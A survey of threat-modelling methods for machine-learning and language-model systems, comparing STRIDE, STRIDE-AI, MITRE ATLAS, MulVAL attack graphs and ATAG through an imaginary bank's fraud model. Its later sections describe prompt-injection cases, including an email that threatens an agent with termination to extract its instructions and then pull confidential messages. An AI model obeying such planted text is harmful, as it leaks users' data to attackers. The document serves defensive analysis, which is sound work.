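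That example concerns Husky AI, a program that decides whether a picture shows a husky. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool proposed 96 threats from the diagram, many of them repetitive. The blogger found that most attacks on machine learning fitted STRIDE easily, but perturbation did not. Analysts have linked perturbation to four of STRIDE's six categories. The blogger called it spoofing in one place and tampering in another, and Shostack also called it tampering. Marshall and colleagues compare it to elevation of privilege if the attacker obtains a particular wrong answer, and to denial of service if any wrong answer will do.

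The disagreement matters because analysts use the category to choose a control. They would usually choose authentication for spoofing and authorisation for elevation of privilege. Neither control stops a valid payment from a customer who has logged in properly. Marshall and colleagues recommend controls that include a minimum time between queries, training on adversarial examples and an alert when several classifiers disagree strongly about an input. An analyst would think of the last two only if they knew how learned models fail.

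In the same post, Shostack conceded that he would not generally expect an analysis centred on STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. The table includes its last row because evasion was already known from the research literature. A team that had never heard of evasion could check the scoring service against all six STRIDE categories and still miss it.

Ordinary threat modelling can cover a learned model only if someone on the team knows about machine learning. Marshall and colleagues observed that the skills of security engineers and data scientists typically don't overlap, and wrote their guidance partly to help the two groups talk to each other. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to a pedestrian-detection system and assigns security duties to eight roles, including a data engineer who is expected to understand adversarial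 machine learning.

Analysts can also overlook the data if they assume that flows inside a trust boundary are secure. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare study, the analysts drew eight trust boundaries and made this assumption about each one. Hernan and colleagues had warned against ignoring such flows. At the bank, the assumption would exempt the flow from the label table to the training job, because both are in the model team's environment. That flow carries any false label the investigator didn't catch into the next model.

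### What practitioners wrote in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, Shostack left open whether analysts should treat attacks on models as subsets of STRIDE or write a new list. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) provides one for language models. He keeps the data-flow diagram, which he thinks needs no extension, and still applies STRIDE to the whole system. But he accepts that STRIDE may not always bring out threats unique to language models, so he adds a list of eight threats to check for in the parts of the system that use a language model. They include prompt injection, bad or poisoned training data, over-reliance on the model and bias.

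He intends these as prompts rather than categories, and expects analysts to sometimes find threats that are hard to classify. That would make the dispute over how to classify evasion less important. However, the eight do not include evasion of a numerical model like the bank's.

Shostack kept the list short on purpose. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a summary of his August talk at the Black Hat security conference, teams working through long catalogues of AI threats rediscover things that STRIDE already covers. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, his colleague Dandy reports the same from work with clients. But she also writes that engineers can't threat model a language model the way they would a traditional database, and the coming second edition of Shostack's book has two new chapters on AI systems.

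Microsoft has published advice on both sides. Microsoft (2026) said that traditional threat models fail to account for data poisoning and prompt injection, and that AI removes the separate trust zones that Microsoft's development process had assumed. This was eight weeks before the post that described AI as software. Microsoft credits both posts to Yonatan Zunger, one of its deputy heads of security.

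The claim about poisoning is too strong for any team that puts its training data on the diagram, as the table shows. The claim about trust zones is more persuasive, at least for language models. The investigators' assistant described earlier receives the bank's instructions and a fraudster's payment reference together. The diagram can show that these inputs come from parties with different privileges, but nothing inside the model reliably keeps them separate. Zunger acknowledges this weakness in a later post and recommends leaving every access decision to ordinary deterministic software.

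Other Microsoft pages combine the two positions. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that the new attack surfaces don't fit neatly into classic threat models, then advises teams to begin by mapping where untrusted data enters, which a data-flow diagram can show. *Complete AI threat modeling* still refers readers to the 2019 guidance.

Novack takes a position between "nothing new" and the belief that AI requires entirely new methods. The course he helped design teaches security practitioners how data pipelines work and how models learn before it covers threats. This is one way to provide the special training Shostack thought analysts would need.

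The help available to a team also depends on whether it trains a model, runs one that somebody else trained, or calls one over the internet, a distinction drawn in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI*. Shostack wrote PHANTOM-B for teams that call language models, and left out the threats to those who train them. The bank could use it for the investigators' assistant, but not for the payment model it trains each month. The list of 78 specific machine learning risks that the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published in 2020 is a closer match for that model. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* (2020), Shostack found the list more like a library than a checklist, and expected using it to take longer than a session with STRIDE.

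## The view that learned models need their own assets and threat categories

The customer who crafts a payment to score below 0.9 and the criminal ring that plants a backdoor both attack the system without breaking an access rule. They damage a statistical property, such as how well the training data represents the payments the model will score. Supporters of new methods argue that lists written for conventional software give analysts no reason to check such properties.

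Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, describe how some companies have attacked competitors without a break-in, by publishing biased data in the hope that the competitors would train on it and make worse products. Checking that the files came from their real owner and were not altered on the way would not reveal the bias, because the owner introduced it when choosing which records to include.

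They also discuss validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training. Developers often stop when the model's error on this data starts to rise, because the rise suggests that the model is memorising its training data. Altering a single validation record may be enough to raise the error and end training too early. STRIDE would lead an analyst to consider tampering with the validation data, but not to realise that altering one record could be enough.

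### From an asset's function to a threat

Mauri and Damiani's method, STRIDE-AI, begins with six groups of assets: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. Data covers everything from the written requirements to the model's outputs. Models include the learning algorithm, its settings and the trained model. Artefacts include the system's architecture and hardware design.

Analysts then use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways each part of a system can fail and what would follow. The method began in the military and spread to the aerospace, nuclear and car industries. STRIDE-AI applies FMEA in four steps, which the imaginary bank could use on its label table.

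1. List the asset's functions. The label table tells the training job which past payments were frauds.
2. List the prerequisites, including the functions of other assets on which these depend. The table depends on customers reporting fraud, on investigators judging the reports correctly, and on unreported payments being legitimate.
3. List the failure modes, meaning the defects that would stop the asset from doing its job, with their causes and effects. Someone might flip enough labels to mislead the next model, or frauds might go unreported.
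4. Map each failure mode to a threat, using STRIDE.

Listing the prerequisites exposes the ring's backdoor because it shows that the bank relies on customers to report bad payments, and the ring never reports any. An analyst who asks only who can write to the label table will think of the investigators and the case-handling program, but not of the customers.

Mauri and Damiani assign the first step to the people responsible for each asset and the last to security analysts. They provide guiding questions, such as what has gone wrong with the asset before and what the customer would notice if it failed. A failure's severity can set a minimum for the severity of any threat that would cause it. Some failures on their list, such as data that was unrepresentative from the start, need no attacker.

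### Six redefined properties

STRIDE-AI keeps the six STRIDE threats but redefines the security property each one violates. The examples in the last column apply the definitions to the bank.

| Threat | Property | Meaning for a learned model | A violation at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An output verifiably came from the model | A program inserts scores the model never produced |
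| Tampering | Integrity | Unauthorised outsiders cannot change or add to information used or produced during the model's life | An intruder flips labels |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | The bank cannot show which model blocked a payment |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output | A partner firm learns whose records were in the training set |
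| Denial of service | Availability | The model's outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise | Poisoned labels make the scores meaningless |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | A stranger scores payments through a partner's connection |

Availability differs most from its usual meaning. Under STRIDE-AI, the scoring service would count as unavailable if it answered every request immediately but with a random number, even though an engineer would normally call it available. An attacker who adds enough random records to the training data is therefore carrying out a denial of service under STRIDE-AI.

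Mauri and Damiani also define confidentiality for a training set more exactly. A model *F* is trained on a set *f*, and a second model *F′* is trained on a copy of *f* in which a random entry *r* replaces one entry *e*. The training set is confidential if, for every choice of *e*, observing *F* reveals no more about *e* than observing *F′* does. Some kinds of model cannot meet this condition. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, gives each new payment the label of the most similar past payment. It must store its training set to do this, so anyone who receives the model also receives the data.

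The new definitions don't fully solve the problem of the crafted payment. The customer is authorised to send it, the score comes from the model, and nobody has altered any stored data. Availability fits best, since approving a fraud is not a useful output, but the model still works on almost every other payment. Mauri and Damiani list evasion as an attack on deployed models, and they require all six properties for that asset. An analyst who uses their list will consider evasion, but the list doesn't settle the dispute over its category or identify a control. FMEA is more helpful because analysts use it to check whether the model does its job, regardless of whether anyone exceeded their permissions.

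### The solar farms

Mauri and Damiani tried STRIDE-AI on a system from TOREADOR, an EU research project. The system predicts equipment failures at solar farms run by the energy company Lightsource. At each site, sensors send readings to a logger card, which signs them. Lightsource's platform labels the readings and streams them as training data to the TOREADOR platform, which trains the model. Lightsource's staff use the model's predictions to plan maintenance.

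They worked through two assets in detail, the training data stream and the trained model. The data stream needs authenticity and integrity, so they examined spoofing and tampering. An attacker could spoof either platform to the other. For tampering, they drew a small tree with two alternatives, adding false records or flipping the labels on real ones. An expert can delete the first branch because the logger cards sign every genuine reading, but must keep the second because Lightsource adds the labels after the card has signed.

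The bank could make the same mistake with the earlier control of comparing past payments with fingerprints kept elsewhere. A fingerprint taken when the payment is made protects the amount and the payee, but not the label that an investigator adds three weeks later.

The trained model needs integrity and availability. An attacker can reduce its availability by slowing it down, for instance by moving it from a GPU to a CPU, which doubles the delay and makes its predictions out of date.

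Mauri and Damiani ranked the threats using DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme that averages five scores from 1 to 10, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing the data stream scored 4.0, tampering with it 4.4 and tampering with the model 5.2, all medium risk. They acknowledge that DREAD scores are subjective and recommend the scheme only for a quick first assessment. Tampering with the model, the highest-scoring attack, requires access to the computing platform but little knowledge of machine learning, so an analyst using an ordinary threat model might well have found it too.

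### Looking up threats from a diagram

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, object that STRIDE-AI's mapping is manual and that its evaluation used a single case and no outside users. Their tool, ThreatFinderAI, automates much of the work in seven steps.

The user first states which asset and security property matter most, then draws the system in a diagram editor. The editor offers 72 symbols for AI assets, taken from a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The tool then identifies the assets in the drawing and looks up the threats to each one in catalogues from ENISA, MITRE and OWASP (the last two are described below). The user chooses the relevant threats, and the tool suggests controls. An optional last step simulates the remaining financial risk.

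The tool's designers advise users to draw the data collection even if another company collected the data and supplied a trained model, because without that symbol the tool can't look up poisoning threats. The designers call the linked catalogues an attack graph, but the links connect threats to assets and life-cycle stages rather than one attack step to the next.

To test the tool, four experts first used the literature to compile by hand a list of 44 threats to a platform that collects clinical data and trains models on it. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool. According to the experts, four of the seven (two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist) found all the relevant threats.

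This is encouraging, but the experiment tested recognition. The tool's catalogues held 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found, so participants had to pick the relevant ones from a list. The experiment couldn't show whether they would notice a threat missing from the catalogues or, because all seven used the tool, how they would have done without it.

In a second test, a law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The architect drew a diagram of the system, and the tool identified ten assets, four of them relevant to confidentiality. The tool suggested six threats to customer information, which the architect narrowed to two new ones. The firm might send personal data to the model's provider in a prompt, or the model might put sensitive or copyrighted text into a letter. Anonymising the prompts and having someone check each letter would reduce both risks.

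For the simulation, the experts gave ranges instead of single figures. They expected between zero and five losses of customers in ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. The tool fitted a probability distribution to each range, sampled both 100,000 times, and gave a middle estimate of about 1.8 million francs. Multiplying the midpoints, 2.5 losses of 300,000 francs, gives 750,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of distributions, and von der Assen and colleagues concede that there isn't enough data on AI risks to prove such estimates correct.

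### Additions for language models and agents

Mauri and Damiani's tables have no entry for prompt injection. Two later proposals extend STRIDE to cover prompt injection and other attacks on language models and on agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling other software).

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to agents. It covers prompt injection, poisoning the context or memory an agent works from, subverting its reasoning, and inducing it to use a tool unsafely. If the bank let its investigators' assistant close cases by itself, text in a fraudster's payment reference could make the assistant close a case without misleading any investigator. An analyst using the seventh category would examine the permission that allows this.

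ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several vision models each list the threats they find in a diagram, and a language model combines their lists. The team trained and tested the vision models on about 1,200 software-generated records. Before this training, one model found only prompt injection in an example diagram. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe use of tools.

Bandara and colleagues call the platform accurate, but they support this with examples and training curves rather than a count of threats found and missed. The curves show signs of overfitting, which means the model did better on the diagrams it was trained on than on others. A count on generated diagrams would also be weak evidence of how the platform handles a real bank's diagram.

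The second proposal, of May 2026, is also called STRIDE-AI but is unrelated to Mauri and Damiani's method and doesn't cite it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, give each original category a new meaning:

- Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, for example with a fake service that records users' prompts.
- Tampering becomes poisoning data or models.
- Repudiation becomes losing the records that trace an output to its source.
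- Information disclosure becomes model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers.
- Denial of service becomes exhausting the computing power that a model needs.
- Elevation of privilege becomes bypassing the model's safety training.

An analyst would place these on a data-flow diagram, build attack trees from them and multiply likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. The categories suit the investigators' assistant better than the payment model. None clearly includes evasion of a numerical model, although the method recommends software for testing it.

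Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their proposal on one chatbot in a sandbox. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they cleaned retrieved documents and marked them as separate from the instructions, 15% succeeded. The drop is evidence that those two controls work, but it doesn't show that the new categories help analysts find threats, since prompt injection was already well known.

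### The catalogues

All these methods depend on records of known attacks compiled by others. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which organises attacks on AI systems into tactics and techniques, as its older ATT&CK list does for conventional systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as gaining access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes several lists. The table compares ATLAS and the OWASP lists with the NIST taxonomy and the Berryville Institute's list, both introduced earlier.

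| Catalogue | Edition | What it contains | Use at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 2026, updated monthly | Tactics, techniques, countermeasures and case studies | Steps for an attack tree |
| NIST AI 100-2 | 2025 | Classes of attack, by stage, goal and what the attacker can do and knows | Shared terms and assumptions about the attacker |
| OWASP Top 10 for language model applications | 2025 | Ten kinds of vulnerability, with prompt injection first | The investigators' assistant |
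| OWASP AI Exchange | Continuously revised | Threats and controls for AI systems generally | Choosing controls |
| Berryville Institute | 2020 | 78 risks in a generic machine learning system, with a top ten | Reviewing the payment model's design |

The July edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. Only gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it are new. This partly supports those who think ordinary security is enough, since attackers of AI systems mostly want what other attackers want, though they use different techniques to get it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, accordingly call traditional security models essential but say they don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The banks Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds were among the contributors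 to the project they describe.

Each ATLAS technique also has a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in research. The next two levels are "demonstrated" and "realized". Each technique is also labelled with the kind of system it affects, so when the bank analyses the payment model, it can set aside techniques that apply only to generative models or agents.

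### Turning a technique into a leaf

In the bank's attack tree, the evasion route begins with learning how the model reacts. The only method considered so far was sending test payments. Another, listed in ATLAS, is acquiring public AI artefacts, meaning the data, software, settings and models that an organisation or its staff have published. An attacker can use these to build a stand-in for the real model and search for evasions on it. ATLAS labels this entry as applying to predictive models and gives it the maturity level "realized".

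Before adding this to the tree, the analyst checks whether it could happen at the bank. Suppose the bank's data scientists have described the model's features in a blog post and released a sample of anonymised payments for a competition. "Learn how the model reacts" then becomes an OR node with two branches. The first is the existing leaf for test payments, and the second is an AND node with two new leaves, finding useful artefacts and training a stand-in model on them.

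ATLAS doesn't supply probabilities or costs, so the analyst has to estimate them. Suppose the ring finds useful artefacts with probability 0.2 for €500, and then trains a good enough stand-in with probability 0.5 for €1,500. The new branch succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It costs €2,000, compared with €4,000 for test payments, so the cheapest evasion falls from €5,000 to €3,000.

The new branch makes the most difference after the bank limits test payments. The limit cuts the chance of learning through them from 0.5 to 0.1 but doesn't affect an attacker working from published data. If the two branches succeed or fail independently, a ring that tries both learns how the model reacts with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If the stand-in is as useful as direct probing, evasion then succeeds with probability 0.19 × 0.4 = 0.076, almost twice the 0.04 calculated earlier. The chance that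 at least one of the tree's three routes works rises from 0.116 to 0.149.

The entry also suggests a possible control. If the bank hosts the sample itself and requires registration, it will have at least some record of who took it.

MITRE also uses ATLAS to analyse agents already in use. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. It matched patterns of behaviour to techniques, diagrammed how the attacks proceed, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. In an attack tree, a chokepoint would appear as a leaf shared by many branches, and blocking it would weaken them all.

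### Trust as an asset, and the attacks named in law

Specialists who want to start from assets disagree on which ones to include. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list eight types: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, training and design settings, the criteria for checking a model, and the results of those checks. An attacker could read or change any of these.

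Microsoft also advises teams to start with assets rather than attacks, but its list of assets includes users' safety and their trust in the system. It warns that teams often give too little protection to abstract assets such as trust and correctness, even though failures there do the most lasting damage. It recommends that teams decide early what the system must never do.

If the model keeps blocking legitimate payments, customers may lose trust and stop answering the bank's messages and reporting frauds, which would leave the next model with worse labels. An attacker could cause this by provoking false alarms. STRIDE has no category for a loss of trust, so an analyst would have to trace it from an effect that its categories do cover. FMEA makes this easier because its questions include what the customer will see and experience.

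Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Because the general duty refers to unauthorised parties, a provider who reads the article only as a rule about access would overlook poisoning and evasion by authorised customers.

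These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties would probably not apply to the bank's payment model, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

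### Lists that multiply and age

Critics can point to how fast the lists of techniques grow. ATLAS had 30 techniques in MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes, 66 in the September 2025 edition and 101 by May 2026 (MITRE, 2026). The lists also overlap. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces AI-focused techniques in ATT&CK, so an analyst may have to check both ATLAS and ATT&CK. Two unrelated methods now share the name STRIDE-AI, and ASTRIDE credits Mauri and Damiani's 2021 version to "Zhou et al."

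A long list also takes time to apply. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that frameworks such as ATLAS require defenders to re-examine the whole product for every attack. Under their approach, the bank would record once what each weakness lets an attacker do to each asset. For example, customers can add to the payment history but can't change existing records. When researchers publish a new poisoning attack, the bank can check whether an attacker could carry it out just by adding records, without starting again from the diagram.

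This also limits the damage when a list goes out of date. Mauri and Damiani's questions about functions and failures still apply to a language model, even though their tables of known attacks don't include prompt injection. They say analysts must keep updating the failure modes. ThreatFinderAI wasn't designed specifically for language models, but it could analyse the law firm's system because its catalogues had entries for such models.

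Defenders of the lists reply that the lists teach analysts what to look for. Shostack concedes that he wouldn't expect STRIDE to reveal perturbation attacks without special training, which supports their case, since an analyst who has read one description of evasion knows to ask about it in the next system. The ThreatFinderAI experiment also gives them some support, because a pharmacist with little understanding of AI found every relevant threat. But the same participant struggled to identify the assets, and three others missed threats that were in the tool's catalogues. Analysts still need to know enough about how a learned model is built to recognise which entries apply to it.

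## The view that attack paths should be generated and scored by software

Catalogues list attacks one at a time, but an intruder can combine them. Someone might exploit a flaw in the imaginary bank's public website, use the web server to reach the store of past payments, add false records and wait for the monthly retraining. Databases of software flaws cover the start of this attack and ATLAS covers the end, but an analyst still has to notice that one leads to the other. Supporters of automation want software to find such combinations from a description of the system and score them, so that the bank knows which to block first.

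Supporters mainly argue that people can't list the combinations by hand. One part of the cash-machine tree described earlier contained 900 attacks, and a bank's network is much larger than a cash machine. Every new server or firewall rule can also open new routes.

Bitton and colleagues add that existing tools for generating and scoring attack paths include too little information about learned models. These tools record which software a machine runs, who may open its files and which other machines it can reach, but not what the files are for. They therefore treat altering a model's training data like altering any other file, even though it can change the model's decisions, which take effect far beyond the machine that stores the data.

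### Facts, rules and privileges

A logical attack graph is a network of attack steps that software derives from facts about a system. Bitton and colleagues build theirs with MulVAL, an open-source program that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel presented in 2005. Many of MulVAL's facts come automatically from network scanners and public databases of software flaws. Specialists then write interaction rules, which state what an attacker gains when certain facts hold. One general rule lets the attacker run code on a machine under three conditions:

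- A program on the machine accepts connections from the network.
- The program has a flaw that someone can exploit remotely to gain privileges.
- The attacker can reach the program over the network.

Each privilege the attacker gains becomes a new fact, which may satisfy a condition of another rule. For example, an attacker who controls the bank's web server can reach every machine that the firewall lets that server reach. MulVAL keeps applying the rules until they produce nothing new. In the resulting graph, a rule works like an AND node in an attack tree because all its conditions must hold, and a privilege works like an OR node because any one rule that grants it is enough.

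The graph shows each privilege only once, however many routes lead through it, which helps keep the graph manageable. According to Bitton and colleagues, MulVAL runs in time polynomial in the size of the input, whereas other tools take exponential time.

They also describe a logical attack graph as representing all possible attack scenarios, but it represents only those that its rules describe. Unless someone writes a rule for telephone fraud, the graph will omit it, as the hand-drawn payment tree did.

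### How access to a data store becomes influence over decisions

Bitton and colleagues extend MulVAL with facts about learned models. One fact links a model to its learning algorithm, its training data and the machines that store the model and the data. Others describe the jobs that convert data from one form to another, and the monitoring program that can trigger retraining.

Several short rules build on these facts. Anyone who can read the model file has access to the model and therefore knows how it works. If a group of machines stores and processes the data together, the data counts as present on every worker machine, so an attacker who breaks into any of them can reach it.

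The rule for one kind of poisoning has ten conditions. In words, an attacker can make a model decide wrongly if:

- the attacker is malicious, and the system contains the model;
- attacks prepared on a similar model also work on this one;
- the attacker knows what task the model performs, and has similar data for training a stand-in;
- the model is vulnerable to poisoning;
- the attacker can write to the training data and to the labels;
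- the organisation keeps retraining the model;
- the attacker can send inputs to the model afterwards.

Without the new facts, MulVAL would treat the ability to write to a database as an ordinary privilege. The extended version includes the fact that the database holds a model's training data, so it can derive that an attacker with write access can influence the model's decisions.

The rule doesn't depend on how the attacker got write access. Every customer of the bank has some, because payments and fraud reports enter the training data. If an analyst enters this as a fact, MulVAL can find a poisoning route that involves no break-in. But a network scanner wouldn't supply it, because it concerns how the bank uses the data rather than how it has set up its machines. Someone must also enter the fact that the model is vulnerable to poisoning.

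### Two routes through one network

Bitton and colleagues demonstrate the extension on a small, deliberately vulnerable network. The network has a public web server, a prediction service that answers queries from the internet, and a feature store that holds the training data. A training server produces a new model every hour. Two firewalls control the traffic.

MulVAL finds two main routes to a wrong decision. In one, the attacker poses as an ordinary client, sends queries to the prediction service and uses the answers to craft an input that evades the model. In the other, the attacker takes over the web server through a software flaw and from there reaches the feature store. A second flaw, in the store's database, lets the attacker poison the next model by changing its training data.

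Bitton and colleagues score a route by multiplying together the likelihoods of exploiting each vulnerability along it, then multiplying the result by the impact. For software flaws, they base the likelihood on how complex the flaw is to exploit, as rated in CVSS, the standard severity score for such flaws. Low complexity gives 0.71, medium 0.61 and high 0.35. For attacks on models, they assign the same three values according to how well the attack performs. The impact is 0.33 for tampering alone and 0.66 for tampering combined with denial of service.

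| Route | Vulnerabilities exploited | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Model (0.61) | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Break-in and poisoning | Web server (0.71), feature store (0.61), model (0.35) | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Poisoning would do more damage, but it requires two successful break-ins first, so Bitton and colleagues recommend dealing with evasion before poisoning.

This order depends on one doubtful number. The worked example gives the poisoning attack a likelihood of 0.35 because its performance is low. But the paper's general formula assigns 0.71 to low performance and 0.35 to high. The example makes more sense, since an attack that performs poorly should succeed less often. With the formula's value, the poisoning route would score 0.203 and evasion 0.201, which would reverse the order.

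The routes are useful regardless of the numbers. They show that repairing the web server would close the poisoning route but would not prevent evasion, which needs only the access every client has. An analyst with separate lists of software flaws and model attacks might miss that the model's security depends partly on the web server.

The graph was readable partly because Bitton and colleagues limited it to one type of threat and two attack techniques. A full graph of a bank's network would be far larger, and its users would rely more on the scores to decide where to look.

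### How eight experts ranked the attacks

CVSS has no scores for attacks such as evasion and poisoning, so Bitton and colleagues created a similar system for them. It scores each attack by what the attacker needs to have and know, how complex the attack is, how well it performs and what harm it does.

The weights for these attributes came from the analytic hierarchy process, which turns many small judgements into numbers. Eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning compared the attributes two at a time. For example, they judged whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain data similar to the training set or to control a sensor's readings, and rated the difference on a nine-level scale.

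The method arranges the attributes in groups so that experts compare only those at the same level. Ten attributes in a single group would take 45 comparisons, while two groups of five would take 21, including one between the groups. The method also checks whether each expert's answers are consistent. If an expert calls A three times as hard to obtain as B, and B twice as hard as C, then A should be about six times as hard as C. Experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them.

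Bitton and colleagues then measured agreement between the experts using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. W was 0.75, and they count anything above 0.6 as strong agreement. They averaged the experts' weights and used the averages to score each attack.

| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Model extraction by sending queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only the model's decisions | 7.9 |
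| Membership inference by sending queries | 7.7 |
| Poisoning with access to training data, but not to the model's details | 6.3 to 6.8 |
| Poisoning with full knowledge of the system | 5.6 |

The top attacks score highly because the attacker needs little more than the ability to send queries. Poisoning scores low, despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training set, which the experts considered difficult to get.

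That judgement suits a company that keeps its training data behind a firewall, but not the imaginary bank, whose customers add to the training data every day. If the bank used the scores unchanged, it would probably give poisoning too little attention. The experts also thought attacks were much harder when the operator tests each new model on live traffic or extracts features from the raw data. The bank does both, so it would need to raise some scores and lower others to fit its own system. Strong agreement among eight experts doesn't show that attackers would find the same attacks easy.

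### Attack graphs for agents

Bitton and colleagues wrote their rules for models that make predictions. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. Its facts record which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the final output, which tools each can use, and which agents exchange data or contact outside systems. They also record the language model behind each agent and any missing safeguard, such as a check on incoming text.

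MulVAL also needs data on which attacks work on each language model. Gandhi and colleagues found no standard database of such weaknesses, so they started one. It had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and their own attacks. Each record names the attack and the model version, links them to the OWASP and ATLAS catalogues, and gives the attack success rate if anyone has measured it. One record describes an attack that uses a single planted file to extract information from a version of Llama 3 and succeeds 64% of the time.

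ATAG scores an agent's risk as its attack success rate multiplied by its impact, which it estimates roughly from the number of the agent's connections with other agents. It scores a path's risk as the product of the risks along it. When several routes lead to the same privilege, ATAG uses the highest-scoring one, while Bitton and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one works.

Suppose the bank replaces its investigators' assistant with three agents in a row. A reader summarises the payment reference, an adviser recommends a verdict, and a closer closes the case. If hostile text gets past them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the path scores 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. Each agent's own score is its probability multiplied by its number of connections. The adviser has two connections and the others have one each, so the reader scores 0.6, the adviser 1.0 and the closer 0.8. The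 adviser ranks as the riskiest agent, although only the closer can close a case wrongly.

Counting connections is therefore a poor measure of harm. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) instead judges impact by the attacker's goal at the end of the path. It draws attack-defence trees for systems built on language models and combines CVSS ratings of how easily an attacker could exploit each step.

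The path score of 0.24 also assumes that the agents resist independently, so it may be too low if all three run on the same language model.

### The trip planner and the email responder

Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on two applications, both running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The first plans trips. One agent extracts the destination from the user's request, another researches it on the web, and a third writes the itinerary. The attacker slips an instruction into the request telling the planner to prefer a particular blog. The blog contains hidden text praising a bar at a location the attacker has chosen. The research agent reads the text, and the final itinerary sends the traveller there.

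The second application answers email. An orchestrating agent directs four others, which fetch, categorise, prioritise and reply to messages. The attacker sends an email that threatens the categorising agent with termination and demands its instructions. The agent includes them in its output, and the replying agent sends them to the attacker. Knowing these instructions, the attacker writes a second email that gets the replying agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and return extracts.

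ATAG produced a graph of each attack, and Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it captured every weakness and path they had demonstrated. The graphs show that one missing check on incoming text can affect an agent several steps later. However, the researchers had devised the attacks themselves and written rules to match. Under one rule, which closely describes the trip planner, an agent is vulnerable to misinformation if it produces the final output, receives data from an agent that an attacker can misdirect online, and runs on a model that accepts planted content. The tests show that MulVAL can represent such attacks, but not that ATAG would find one its designers hadn't thought of.

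They also don't test the scoring. Gandhi and colleagues give no numerical path score for either application. Their database record for the attack that reveals the email responder's instructions has no success rate, so ATAG can't calculate the product.

### Simulating an attack on a rental fleet

Path scores rank attacks but don't estimate how much a company could lose or should spend on defences. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation to estimate both.

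They divide a system into blocks arranged in levels, with links along which an attack can spread. Each type of attack has a probability of entering through each outer block, or through several at once. Each block has a probability of failing to stop an attack from outside, and another of failing to stop one arriving from each neighbouring block. The simulation then works as follows:

1. Draw the number of attacks in the year at random.
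2. For each attack, draw where it enters and whether the blocks there stop it.
3. If it gets in, follow it along the links and draw whether each further block stops it.
4. Draw the losses for the blocks it reached, and add up the year's total.
5. Repeat this thousands of times to obtain a distribution of yearly losses.

Tests of a model can supply some of the probabilities. In one example, a classifier of handwritten digits correctly labels about 87% of images altered by an attack of fixed strength, and about 93% with any of three defences. Camacho and colleagues would set the probability of failing to protect the classifier at about 0.13 without a defence and 0.07 with one, then allow for uncertainty around each figure.

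Estimating how often attackers will choose this system is harder, because they can choose another. In the simulation, each attacker picks the target and method with the highest expected benefit. The defender doesn't know the attacker's preferences, so each run draws them at random from a plausible range. The share of runs in which the attacker picks this system is the estimate of its chance of becoming the target. A defence can therefore help by stopping attacks or by making another target more attractive.

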